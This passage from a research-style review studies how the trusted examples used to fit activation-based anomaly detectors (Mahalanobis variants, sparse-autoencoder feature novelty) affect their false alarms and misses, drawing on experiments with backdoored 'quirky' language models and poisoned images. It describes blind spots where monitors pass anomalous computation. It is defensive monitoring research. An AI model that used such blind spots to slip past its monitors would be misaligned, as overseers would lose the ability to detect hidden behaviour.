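Researchers who work on image classifiers have measured this kind of false alarm with pictures that show classes the network already knows but differ in appearance, for instance because of blur, noise or a change of style. They call this difference covariate shift. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a test that counts such pictures as normal. Existing detectors did worse on this test and were likely to flag the shifted pictures as out-of-distribution.

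*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) had found a similar drop and attributed it to detectors relying too heavily on covariate shift. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics recognised such shifts almost perfectly, so recognising them doesn't require understanding what a picture shows. This evidence is indirect for activation-density detectors, because most of the many kinds of detector in the benchmarks don't fit a density to activations. However, the formula for a missing group predicts the same error.

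*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) explains that whether these alarms count as errors depends partly on definition. Some earlier researchers thought a detector should flag every covariate-shifted image. Others objected that a model should generalise to such images, so a detector should let them pass. A third convention, failure detection, counts a shifted image as normal only if the classifier labels it correctly, on the grounds that stopping a mistake shouldn't count against a detector. This convention suits an operator who wants warning of wrong answers, but not one looking for unusual internal computation, because a backdoored network can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

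Another possible response is to change how the network is trained. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that training classifiers on artificially altered pictures improved detection even when shifted pictures counted as normal, especially in combination with strong scoring methods. The benefit was unclear for anomalies very unlike the training classes. Someone monitoring a network that another company has already trained usually can't retrain it.

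### Easy questions as the trusted set

The closest experiments on language models test whether a detector fitted on easy questions still works on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so 65 counts as the right answer to 21 + 34.

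They ranked the questions in each set by difficulty and called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. In arithmetic, difficulty was mostly the size of the smaller number, and in three geography tasks, a question counted as harder if the city had fewer inhabitants. For science questions, sentiment and textual inference, they used the average loss of a family of other language models. Most of these measures modestly predicted how well the fine-tuned models did, but city size did not. The hard geography questions may therefore be unfamiliar to the detector without being harder for the model.

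The trusted set consisted of Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer, a linear classifier that predicts the answer from the activations. They joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and fitted a Gaussian to these vectors. Each vector has one number per layer, so it has a few dozen dimensions instead of thousands, and a shortage of examples is a much less likely cause of error. They then measured how well the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

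The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. With probes trained by logistic regression, it was 0.997 for placing cities in the northern or southern hemisphere and 1 for multiplication. It was lower for capital cities (0.85), science questions (0.83) and book authors (0.78), the tasks on which the models behaved least differently for Alice and Bob.

They left out a twelfth task, Population, which asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants. Questions about large cities count as easy, so every easy question had the answer yes, and the probes had no contrasting answers to learn from. The easy set excluded "no" answers unintentionally, because city size determined both a question's difficulty and its answer.

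The strong results on the other tasks show that a detector can still rank inputs well after an easy-to-hard shift. But the test made ranking easier than it would be in practice. Alice's hard questions contained the same name as the trusted examples and Bob's never did, so a detector could rank them correctly from the name alone, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

### New names and reversed answers

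Johnston and colleagues removed that shortcut. They made sixteen "Alice-like" names that called for correct answers and sixteen "Bob-like" names that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used the last twelve names of each kind and the hardest quarter, so it combined new names with harder questions. The language models had trained on hard questions and the whole range of names, so much of the test material was new only to the detector.

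For Mistral, adding names to the original two-name task did not improve the Mahalanobis detector's performance on any dataset except modular addition, and in many cases made it much worse. The exception is hard to interpret because modular addition is one of the tasks on which Mistral never properly learned Bob's rule. A high score there may mean only that the detector could still distinguish the two kinds of name.

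The number of trusted names rose from one to four, but the models and the test names also changed, and the test names no longer overlapped with the trusted ones. The result therefore does not show that a broader trusted set harms detection. Johnston and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors had exploited the names, and the result supports that suspicion. Measuring the effect of breadth would require keeping the network and test set fixed and varying only the number of trusted names.

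The earlier probe-based method also did much worse with the larger set of names, so reducing the activations to task-relevant numbers did not remove the problem. EleutherAI, the research group where most of this work took place, had expected this method to do better, because a good probe for the answer should not be affected by who is asking.

Two tasks had a more severe mismatch, which Johnston and colleagues had not intended. In SciQ, a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 per cent of the hard ones. In Population, all the easy normal examples were true and all the hard normal ones were false. The detector was therefore trained on examples where the model answered yes and tested on examples where it answered no.

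| Task | Model | AUROC, average over detectors | AUROC, Mahalanobis on activations, average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Mistral | 0.909 | 0.867 |
| Population | Llama | 0.494 | 0.504 |
| SciQ | Mistral | 0.524 | 0.464 |
| SciQ | Llama | 0.415 | 0.419 |

Mistral's results on Population are good, so the reversal of answers can't explain this table by itself. Llama's failure on SciQ is easier to explain, because the model never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on that task and there was little anomalous behaviour to find. Llama learned Bob's rule on Population, but detection was still no better than chance. In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that Llama's activations for Alice and Bob lay closer together than Mistral's, and that the separation between Alice and Bob activations predicted the detector's success well across models, tasks and layers.

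The SciQ result on Mistral is the best evidence that the reversal hurt detection. Johnston and colleagues measured separation as the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, divided by the total variance. Few detectors did badly when this ratio was above 0.1. SciQ was a notable exception, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that the reversed answers may have contributed. A plausible mechanism is that when Bob's rule gives yes where the truth is no, his wrong answer resembles the trusted examples more than Alice's right answer does. This would also explain an AUROC below 0.5.

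A detector can perform poorly even when the trusted set matches the test data. On the sentiment task, the Mahalanobis detector averaged only 0.597 on Mistral. EleutherAI's plots of the activations at a middle layer showed no separation between trusted and test examples, or between normal and anomalous ones. Adding harder reviews to the trusted set would probably have made little difference.

### The shift that AUROC hides

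Because all these tests compare hard anomalous inputs with hard normal ones, their AUROC stays the same if hardness raises every score.

The Population task shows that this can happen in practice. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations at layer 16 along their main directions of variation. The first direction clearly separated normal from anomalous examples. The second showed a substantial gap between the trusted examples and the normal test examples, perhaps because it tracks the size of the city. Yet the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on this task when its scores were combined across layers.

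An invented example in 100 dimensions shows how both can be true. Suppose that hardness shifts the mean activation by a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100, and that Bob's way of answering shifts it by another 100 in a perpendicular direction. Hard normal inputs then have an average score of 200 and hard anomalous ones an average of 300, and the AUROC is 0.994. But the threshold that passes 99 per cent of easy normal questions is 135.8, and more than 99 per cent of hard normal questions score above it. If the builder had set the threshold on trusted hard questions, it would be about 261, and the same detector would catch about 89 per cent of the hard anomalies at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

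Testing only on hard questions also leaves out easy anomalous inputs, which occur in real traffic. In this example they score 200 on average, the same as hard normal inputs. If easy and hard inputs are equally common in both normal and anomalous traffic, the AUROC over all traffic falls to about 0.87. No threshold can separate the easy anomalous inputs from the hard normal ones, because their score distributions are identical.

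Neither Mallen and colleagues nor Johnston and colleagues report a false-positive rate at a threshold chosen on the easy data, so their experiments don't show how many false alarms an operator would have faced.

### Balancing the reference set

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much coverage helps, although its method does not fit a density. The method searches a set of training images for poisoned ones, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a model trained on them will later make a mistake the attacker chose. The altered images keep their correct labels and look normal to a person.

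The method relies on a very small verified set. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the default is 22 images, made up of two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different image collection converts every image into a feature vector. For a candidate $i$, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between its vector and that of verified image $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The candidate's score is

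$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much more the closest images count. The method removes the candidate if the score reaches 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09, so the method discards a clean image only if the two poisons outweigh all twenty clean examples. This can happen more easily if the verified set contains no clean image of the candidate's own class.

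Han and colleagues kept the feature network fixed and compared two ways of choosing the clean examples. With equal numbers from each class, the method wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images out of 49,500. With examples picked at random regardless of class, it wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200. The method also needed about five confirmed poisons to find most of the others with random selection, compared with two with balanced selection. The size of the gap in wrongly removed images is uncertain, because the totals they report elsewhere for the default balanced set imply between 270 and 505. Even if the highest balanced figure is compared with the lowest random one, random selection led to about three times as many wrongly removed images.

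Sets this small often miss a class by chance. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equally common classes miss at least one class about 79 per cent of the time, and each missing class accounts for a tenth of the data.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues varied the number of reference images used while training the feature network on 100 classes. Accuracy was 52 per cent with 22 references, 74 per cent with 200 and 69 per cent with 500. They conclude that class coverage matters and that size alone doesn't determine the result. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of sampling methods because 22 images can't cover 100 classes, so coverage changed along with size.

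Activation-density detectors may benefit more or less than SAGE did. They don't use confirmed anomalies, which can make clean inputs look anomalous, but they must estimate a covariance, and twenty examples would be far too few for that. With either method, a normal input needs something similar in the reference set to look normal.

### When only easy cases can be trusted

A builder who knows the main groups in normal traffic can use stratified collection, which means gathering a chosen number of trusted examples from each group instead of sampling at random. A random sample of $n$ examples misses a group with share $w$ of traffic with probability $(1-w)^n$. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of traffic, this probability is 0.6 per cent with 100 examples. For one that makes up 0.1 per cent, it is still 37 per cent with 1,000 examples. Each group contributes $w_g\alpha_g$ to the overall false-alarm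 rate, its share of traffic times its own false-alarm rate, so it makes sense to start with the groups where this product is largest. A rare group that the detector nearly always flags can cause more false alarms than a common one that it flags slightly too often. A few dozen checked examples from a group are enough for a rough estimate of $\alpha_g$.

A builder can stratify by language, document length, format or class because trusted examples exist in every category. Balancing SciQ is harder because fewer than ten of 1,000 easy questions would have the answer "false". The builder would have to discard most of the data or search much longer for "false" examples. Population had no trusted examples with the answer "no", because every city in the easy group had at least 30,000 inhabitants. The builder could create some by asking about higher figures, since anyone can verify that Paris does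 not have 50 million inhabitants.

Changing the question in this way separates the answer from the difficulty, but every trusted example is still easy. Stratifying by difficulty would require trusted examples of hard questions, which the builder lacks. If experts can verify hard cases given enough time and money, the builder can broaden the trusted set somewhat, at a high price per example. For a rare and very damaging failure, it may then be reasonable to cover as many cases as possible and accept alarms on everything else. If nobody can verify the hard cases, the builder can add them unchecked, which reduces false alarms but may cause the detector to treat some anomalies as normal.

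If the trusted questions are graded by difficulty, the builder can partly check whether harder questions will cause false alarms. The builder could fit the detector on the easiest half of the verified questions, score the other half, and see how quickly the scores rise with difficulty. A steep rise suggests that the threshold will be too low for harder questions. Little or no rise is encouraging, but relying on it means assuming that the trend continues to questions too hard to verify.

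That assumption could fail under any sampling plan, because a model may use different legitimate mechanisms for easy and hard examples. For instance, it may recall the sum of two small numbers from memory but work out the sum of two large ones by carrying digits. If the trusted set contains only small sums, carrying would be a new mechanism, and the detector might flag it just as it would flag Bob's rule. Nothing in the easy examples indicates which of these two new mechanisms is harmless.

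## One pooled Gaussian or one per class

Suppose a builder has added Portuguese and computer code to an all-English trusted set. A single Gaussian fitted to everything has its mean between the three groups, perhaps where no normal input falls. The builder could instead give each group its own mean and score a new input by its distance from the nearest one. The builder would then need a way to group the trusted examples, and the change would affect which anomalies the detector can catch.

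### Three ways to fit the same examples

The pooled fit is the one used so far, with one mean $\hat\mu$ and one covariance $\hat\Sigma$ for all $n$ trusted examples.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the standard class-conditional version for image classifiers. Each of the $K$ classes has its own mean, but all classes share a tied covariance, estimated from each example's deviation from its own class mean. If $n_k$ trusted examples belong to class $k$, then

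$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} a_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma_W = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(a_i-\hat\mu_k)(a_i-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}$$

$$D^2_{\text{tied}}(a) = \min_k\,(a-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(a-\hat\mu_k)$$

Only the trusted examples need labels, because the score compares a new input with every class and keeps the smallest distance.

A builder can also give each class its own covariance $\hat\Sigma_k$. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, point out that the Mahalanobis distance alone is then no longer adequate, and use the full log-likelihood. As an anomaly score, this amounts to

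$$s(a) = \min_k\left[(a-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(a-\hat\mu_k) + \log\det\hat\Sigma_k\right]$$

The extra term prevents inputs that belong to compact classes from being assigned to widely spread ones. Suppose one class has mean 0 and variance 1, and another has mean 20 and variance 100. An input at 2 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4 from the compact class and 3.24 from the wide one. Adding the logarithm of each variance gives 4 and 7.8, which correctly makes the compact class the more probable source.

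| Fit | Numbers to estimate | With $d = 4{,}096$ and $K = 10$ | Examples needed for an inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $d + d(d+1)/2$ | 8.39 million | At least $d+1$ in total |
| Class means, tied covariance | $Kd + d(d+1)/2$ | 8.43 million | At least $d+K$ in total |
| Separate covariances | $Kd + Kd(d+1)/2$ | 83.9 million | At least $d+1$ in every class |

If all classes share one covariance matrix, the smallest class needs only one example to define its mean, although a mean based on one example is a poor estimate. If each class has its own covariance matrix, the smallest class needs at least 4,097 examples in a language model of width 4,096, and many more for an accurate estimate.

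### Whether classes share a covariance

Lee and colleagues justified the tied covariance with a fact about softmax, the function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be distributed this way. Ahuja and colleagues objected that a classifier can use softmax without its features having this distribution. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its two output clusters had visibly different covariances. They added that Lee and colleagues' argument applies at most to the final layer.

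Their experiments on three image classifiers support the objection. Separate covariances gave a higher AUROC than a tied one in 22 of 27 comparisons, and the tied covariance never led by more than two percentage points. The difference was generally larger at layers further from the output. On a handwritten-digit network, separate covariances raised the AUROC for adversarial images (those altered slightly to fool the classifier) from 84.4 to 85.9 per cent at the output and from 62.6 to 92.0 per cent two layers before it.

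These classifiers had thousands of training images per class, and Ahuja and colleagues first compressed the activations, keeping 99.5 per cent of the variance while removing up to 90 per cent of the dimensions. A builder with only a few hundred trusted examples from each group could not fit a separate covariance for each group to the uncompressed activations. Even with plenty of data, a more flexible model didn't always help. On one set of scene photographs, fitting a mixture of several Gaussians to each class gave an AUROC of 75.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the tied covariance at the same layer.

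### What pooling does to the covariance

Pooling treats the differences between class means as ordinary variation. Let $\pi_k = n_k/n$ be the share of trusted examples in class $k$. If both covariances divide by $n$, then exactly

$$\hat\Sigma = \hat\Sigma_W + \hat\Sigma_B, \qquad \hat\Sigma_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,(\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu)(\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu)^{\top}$$

Suppose two equally common classes in one dimension have means −5 and +5, each with variance 1. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 1 + 25 = 26. An input at 0 has a squared distance of 0 under the pooled fit, the lowest possible score, even though it is five standard deviations from each class mean. With class means, it scores 25. A normal input at +5 scores 0.96 under the pooled fit and 0 with class means.

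No threshold on the pooled score can catch the input at 0 without flagging every normal input. If anomalies are spread around 0 with variance 1, the pooled AUROC is about 0.0004, because nearly every normal input scores as more anomalous than nearly every real anomaly.

A broader trusted set can hide anomalies because each distant group added to a pooled fit widens the Gaussian, including across the empty space between groups. With class means, a new group adds another region of normal behaviour without widening the existing ones. In the earlier example, the mean of a group that started at a squared distance of 100 was still at about 16 when the group made up 5 per cent of the pooled fit set. Giving the group its own mean would reduce that distance to 0.

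The class-conditional fit is more likely to flag harmless groups that the builder forgot to include in the reference set. If such a group lies at 0, the class-conditional detector flags it, while the pooled detector passes it. Pooling avoids this false alarm only because it treats everything between the known groups as normal, whether or not it is harmless.

### When ignoring the classes costs nothing

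Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment on CIFAR-10 pictures and SVHN house numbers seems to contradict the two-class example. Their marginal Mahalanobis distance, the pooled distance computed without class labels, had an AUROC of 93.92 per cent, the same as the class-conditional score of Lee and colleagues.

Linear algebra shows how this can happen. Rescale the activations so that the within-class covariance is the identity, and measure them from the overall mean. The class means $m_1,\dots,m_K$ then span at most $K-1$ directions. Split a new activation into a part $u$ within those directions and a part $v$ perpendicular to them. With $B = \sum_k \pi_k m_k m_k^{\top}$, the two scores are

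$$D^2_{\text{tied}} = \min_k \lVert u-m_k\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad D^2_{\text{pool}} = u^{\top}(I+B)^{-1}u + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the same in both scores. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, the scores can differ in only nine directions. If the anomalies stand out mainly in the other 503, the class labels make little difference to detection.

Kamoi and Kobayashi's results fit this explanation. They still obtained an AUROC of 93.94 per cent using only components 10 to 512 of the pooled covariance. They chose the cutoff arbitrarily, and the highest-variance components need not coincide with the directions between class means. But the nine components they left out were enough to classify the images as accurately as all 512, so those nine must contain most of the differences between classes.

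Pooling should do worse when an anomaly lies between groups and looks normal in every other direction. Adding 99 directions in which the classes don't differ brings the earlier two-class example to 100 dimensions. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the class-conditional detector then catches about 20 per cent of inputs that lie at 0 on the class axis and are otherwise normal. The pooled detector catches just under 1 per cent, so it flags these anomalies no more often than normal inputs. The argument for ignoring classes also fails when there are more classes than dimensions, because the class means may then differ in every direction.

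Kamoi and Kobayashi's other results were mixed. They combined scores from several layers of a different image classifier, tuned the weights on one kind of anomaly, and tested the combined score on others. When CIFAR-10 was the normal data, the pooled version was worse, with an AUROC of 92.9 per cent against 96.5 on one collection of photographs and 93.0 against 98.4 on another. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was two to three points better on both collections.

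### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Even with class means, the detector missed four-fifths of the anomalies in the 100-dimensional example. The anomaly adds 25 to the score, but the other 99 directions contribute random variation with a standard deviation of about 14. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, remove this variation by subtracting the pooled distance:

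$$\text{RMD}(a) = \min_k\left[(a-\hat\mu_k)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_W^{-1}(a-\hat\mu_k)\right] - (a-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(a-\hat\mu)$$

This score compares the activation's probability under the best-fitting class with its probability under all the trusted data together, up to a constant and a factor of two. In the notation above, $\lVert v\rVert^2$ cancels, leaving only the directions in which class means differ. An input at 0 on the class axis now always scores 25, while 99 per cent of normal inputs score below 7, so the detector catches all the anomalies it was missing.

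Ren and colleagues designed the score for anomalies that closely resemble normal data, such as CIFAR-10 images given to a network trained on CIFAR-100. In that example, the 120 highest-variance directions separated the two datasets, and the remaining directions contributed about equally to the distances of both. In their simulation, where the classes and the anomalies differed along only one direction, the AUROC rose from 83.13 to 100 per cent.

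| Network and test | Class-conditional AUROC (%) | Relative AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only, same data | 67.19 | 79.91 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned, same data | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| BERT, pretrained only, chatbot requests | 75.48 | 91.98 |
| BERT, fine-tuned, chatbot requests | 97.92 | 97.62 |
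| BERT, fine-tuned, genomic sequences | 55.87 | 72.04 |

The BERT results on chatbot requests are the most relevant to language models. The classes were kinds of request, such as asking for a bank balance, and the anomalies were requests that fit none of them. Subtracting the pooled distance greatly improved detection when the model had not been trained to distinguish the classes. Fine-tuning on the classes removed the advantage, and Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features useful for separating normal from anomalous inputs. Training did not remove the advantage for a smaller network trained on genomic sequences. Its ordinary class-conditional AUROC peaked at 66.19 per cent early in training and fell to 53.10 as the classifier became more accurate, while the relative score's AUROC improved and then levelled off.

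Janiak and colleagues found a similar pattern across a much wider range of vision models. The relative distance did better than the class-conditional distance in most settings, especially for models pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on the normal images. Its error rate tracked the shape of within-class variation most closely. The pooled distance depended more on the overall covariance and the spread of class means, and the class-conditional distance fell between the two in this respect.

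### Poor results on quirky models

In preliminary experiments on their quirky language models, Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version of relative Mahalanobis distance, which others had used to reject unusual requests during fine-tuning. It performed worse than the ordinary distance, as Mallen and colleagues had also found, and Johnston's group dropped it. They give no figures or explanation, and the simplified score differs from the formula above, so this is weak evidence about the original method.

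The decomposition suggests why subtraction might fail on this task. The trusted examples were all one group, normal answers to easy questions, so the class-conditional and pooled fits are identical and the relative distance defined by Ren and colleagues is zero for every input. If the builder treats "yes" and "no" answers as two classes, the relative distance depends only on the direction from the average "no" to the average "yes". Bob's answers are also "yes" or "no", so they may look ordinary along that direction. Evidence that the model is following Bob's rule is probably in other directions, which the subtraction cancels.

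The same objection applies to the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test, where most of the useful signal lay outside the high-variance directions used for classification. Relative distance suits anomalies that fall between known classes or beyond them along those directions, but it is a poor choice for a mechanism that doesn't change activations along them.

A builder who doesn't know which kind to expect could compute $\min_k\lVert u-m_k\rVert^2$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ separately and give each its own threshold. In the 100-dimensional example, setting each threshold for a 0.5 per cent false-positive rate would catch all the inputs at 0 on the class axis and still monitor the other 99 directions. The overall false-positive rate would be about 1 per cent.

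### Vector length and distances to the other classes

Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) keeps the class means and tied covariance but first divides every activation vector by its length. This is the $\beta = 1$ case of the scaling that Janiak and colleagues studied.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use a further clue. A normal image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an anomaly tends to be more evenly distant from all of them. They therefore subtract a multiple of the variance of the class distances from the smallest distance:

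$$s(a) = \min_k D_k^2(a) - \alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_k\!\left[D_k^2(a)\right]$$

In the two-class example, a normal input at +5 has squared distances of 0 and 100, which have a variance of 2,500. The input at 0 has squared distances of 25 and 25, which have a variance of zero, so the extra term widens the gap between the two inputs.

| Normal data | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis++ AUROC (%) | MahaVar AUROC (%) |
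|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.12 | 90.80 | 91.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 82.75 | 83.80 |
| ImageNet, average of three networks | 80.24 | 87.75 | 88.64 |

Normalising the length accounts for most of the improvement in this table, but its gain partly overlaps with the gain from adding the variance term. On ImageNet, adding the variance term without normalising raised the AUROC to 86.76 per cent. The variance alone scored only 59.91 per cent, so it works as a correction to the nearest distance but can't replace it.

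Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse, in which, late in training, examples of each class gather around their mean and the class means become equally spaced. Equal spacing of $K$ class means needs at least $K-1$ dimensions. One of their networks has only 768 dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the variance term added 0.30 points there, compared with about 1.2 points on each of the other two. They also chose $\alpha$ using validation data that included anomalies. On one network, a value four times too large reduced the validation AUROC from 92.75 to 89.30 per cent, and a builder who has only trusted examples risks a similar loss.

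Janiak and colleagues choose the length scaling using only normal data. For each scaling, they multiply the number of directions in which neighbouring activations typically vary by how steeply within-class variance falls from one direction to the next, then choose the scaling with the smallest product. This usually did better than fixed scaling. But results still varied widely between networks, with the error rate at a 95 per cent true-positive rate ranging from 25.3 to 45.5 per cent across eight of the vision models.

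The evidence from language models is more limited. In tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, normalising the length raised a Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.953 on the thoroughly learned trigger phrase, and from 0.779 to 0.834 at an earlier stage of training. For the trigger hidden in a biography, the AUROC rose only from 0.554 to 0.581, which is still close to chance.

### Averaging within classes without a density

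Lyons Keenan and colleagues also had to choose whether to pool classes in their detector, which correlates a new input's loss with the losses of trusted examples instead of fitting a density. They compared averaging this correlation over all trusted examples with averaging it within each class and keeping the highest average. With the class-wise score, an input needs to resemble only one class, since there is no reason to expect a picture of a frog to resemble trusted pictures of trucks.

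They measured success on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking attacks and penalises rejecting clean images. These are the averages over six or seven attacks:

| Data set | Average over all trusted examples | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.940 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 0.976 | 0.899 |

The traffic-sign result comes entirely from two attacks. Class-wise scoring lowered the score from 0.996 to 0.704 on one and from 0.994 to 0.747 on the other, but did slightly better on the remaining four. Small classes alone probably don't explain the drop, because class averages still helped on Tiny-ImageNet, where the trusted set had 2,500 images for 200 classes, or about a dozen per class.

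In an appendix, they vary the number of trusted CIFAR-10 images from 50 to 2,500 for one attack. Gains were small beyond 250, and with 50 images, five per class, the class-wise score already had an AUROC of 0.988. This supports grouping by class when trusted examples are scarce, but only for a method that averages similarities. Five examples per class would be far too few to estimate separate covariances. Because the classes were always balanced, the test doesn't show what happens when some are missing or under-represented.

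Lyons Keenan and colleagues had no classes to use for language models, so they averaged over all trusted examples and still obtained AUROCs of at least 0.98. The benefit of grouping therefore depends on the score and the task.

### What counts as a class for a language model

An image classifier comes with classes, but a builder monitoring a general-purpose language model has to choose them.

**Task** labels are the natural choice when the operator knows what each request is for, such as when different parts of a product handle summarisation and translation. The chatbot experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that such labels can be very useful even if the model was never trained to predict them. But tasks overlap, so a harmless request to translate and then summarise a report may fall between two groups.

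Subject, language and format are easier to determine automatically. Grouping by these keeps large differences, such as the one between English and computer code, from inflating the covariance. A group can still be too broad to help, since "computer code" might include both one-line database queries and entire programs.

The model's predicted answer is available as a class label for every input with a short list of possible answers. It also seems to matter inside the model. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues mapped a quirky arithmetic model's examples by how their losses varied together, the examples grouped by true or false answers, with Alice and Bob forming smaller clusters within each group. But the predicted answer may result from the anomaly. A nearest-mean score could pass an activation that looks like a normal "no" even though the model answered "yes". Measuring the distance from the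 predicted answer's mean would expose that mismatch, but it would miss a backdoor that makes the activations look like a normal "yes".

Using answer labels as classes also depends on what the trusted set contains. If it contained only easy questions, the class of negative answers would be nearly empty for SciQ and empty for Population.

A builder can also let an algorithm find clusters in the activations. Ahuja and colleagues chose the number of Gaussians in their mixtures with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalizes extra parameters. These clusters follow whatever varies most, which may be the length of the text instead of the mechanism. If the trusted set contains enough similar anomalies, they may form their own cluster.

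### Wrong labels and small groups

Wrong labels partly undo the benefit of class means. In the two-class example, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each class carries the other's label, the estimated means move to $\pm 5(1-2\varepsilon)$ and the within-class variance rises to $1+100\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The score of an input at 0 falls from 25 to about 12 with 1 per cent of labels wrong, and to 3.5 with 5 per cent wrong. In the 100-dimensional version, if the threshold is reset each time to flag 1 per cent of normal inputs, the detection rate falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent with 1 per cent of labels wrong, and to under 2 per cent with 5 per cent wrong. With half the labels wrong, the class means coincide and the tied fit becomes the pooled one.

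Lee and colleagues reported that their detector still performed well after they assigned random labels to part of the CIFAR-10 training data. They also retrained the classifier on those labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on the detector. We would also expect this robustness if most of the signal lay in directions where the classes hardly differ, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for the same kind of network.

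Small classes cause false alarms because their estimated means are inaccurate. Even if the builder knows the tied covariance exactly, a new normal member of class $k$ has an expected squared distance of $d(1+1/n_k)$ from the estimated class mean. With 100 dimensions and five examples in the class, the expected squared distance is 120, compared with 100 from the true mean, and the textbook threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate flags about 17 per cent of new normal members. With 100 examples, it flags about 1.2 per cent. More dimensions require larger classes. At 4,096 dimensions, a class with 50 examples would still have a false-positive rate of about 8 per cent.

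Very fine grouping also leaves less information for estimating the covariance. A set of 750 examples can cover up to 749 directions when pooled, but only 600 when divided into 150 groups of five, because estimating each group's mean uses one degree of freedom. Merging the smallest groups with their nearest neighbours is a reasonable compromise if the means are close enough that the merged Gaussian doesn't cover a large empty region between them.

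## How feature novelty, nearest neighbours and flows use the trusted set

A Gaussian reduces the trusted set to a mean and a covariance, and grouping by class only adds more of these. Feature novelty detectors keep a list of the internal features that have appeared in the trusted set, nearest-neighbour detectors keep the trusted activations themselves, and flows use a neural network to learn a density. None of the three needs class labels. They differ from a Gaussian in how much one trusted example can change the score, which affects how they respond to gaps and contamination in the trusted set.

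### Counting features that have never appeared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $a$ as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j h_j(a)\,w_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j(a)$ is how strongly it fires, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most $h_j(a)$ are zero. In the common top-k design, at most $k$ are positive for any input.

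Johnston and colleagues built a novelty score, the $L_0$ distance, from these features. It counts the features that fire on a new input but fired on none of the trusted examples, regardless of how strongly they fire. An anomaly made up of familiar features in an unusual combination therefore scores zero.

False alarms come from rare normal features. If feature $j$ fires on a fraction $p_j$ of normal inputs, the chance that it is absent from $n$ independent trusted examples is $(1-p_j)^n$. The expected number of new features on a normal input is therefore

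$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_j p_j\,(1-p_j)^n$$

Suppose there are 1,000 rare features that fire independently, each on 1 normal input in 10,000, and that all other features are common enough to appear in any trusted set. With 1,000 trusted examples, the sum is 0.09, and about 9 per cent of normal inputs have at least one feature that never fired in the trusted set. With 50,000 examples, about 0.07 per cent do.

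An operator with only 1,000 examples could wait for two new features before raising an alarm, which would reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.4 per cent if features fired independently. Real features do not, so if the trusted set has no Portuguese, a harmless Portuguese request may activate dozens of unfamiliar features together.

Adding one or two Portuguese examples to the trusted set may not help much. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared which features of a vision transformer were active on different images of the same class. Only about 9 per cent of the features active on either image were active on both. If each image activates the same number of features, about a sixth of one image's features are also active on the other. If texts behave similarly, one Portuguese example would leave most of the next one's features unfamiliar.

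### Predicting novelty from features seen once

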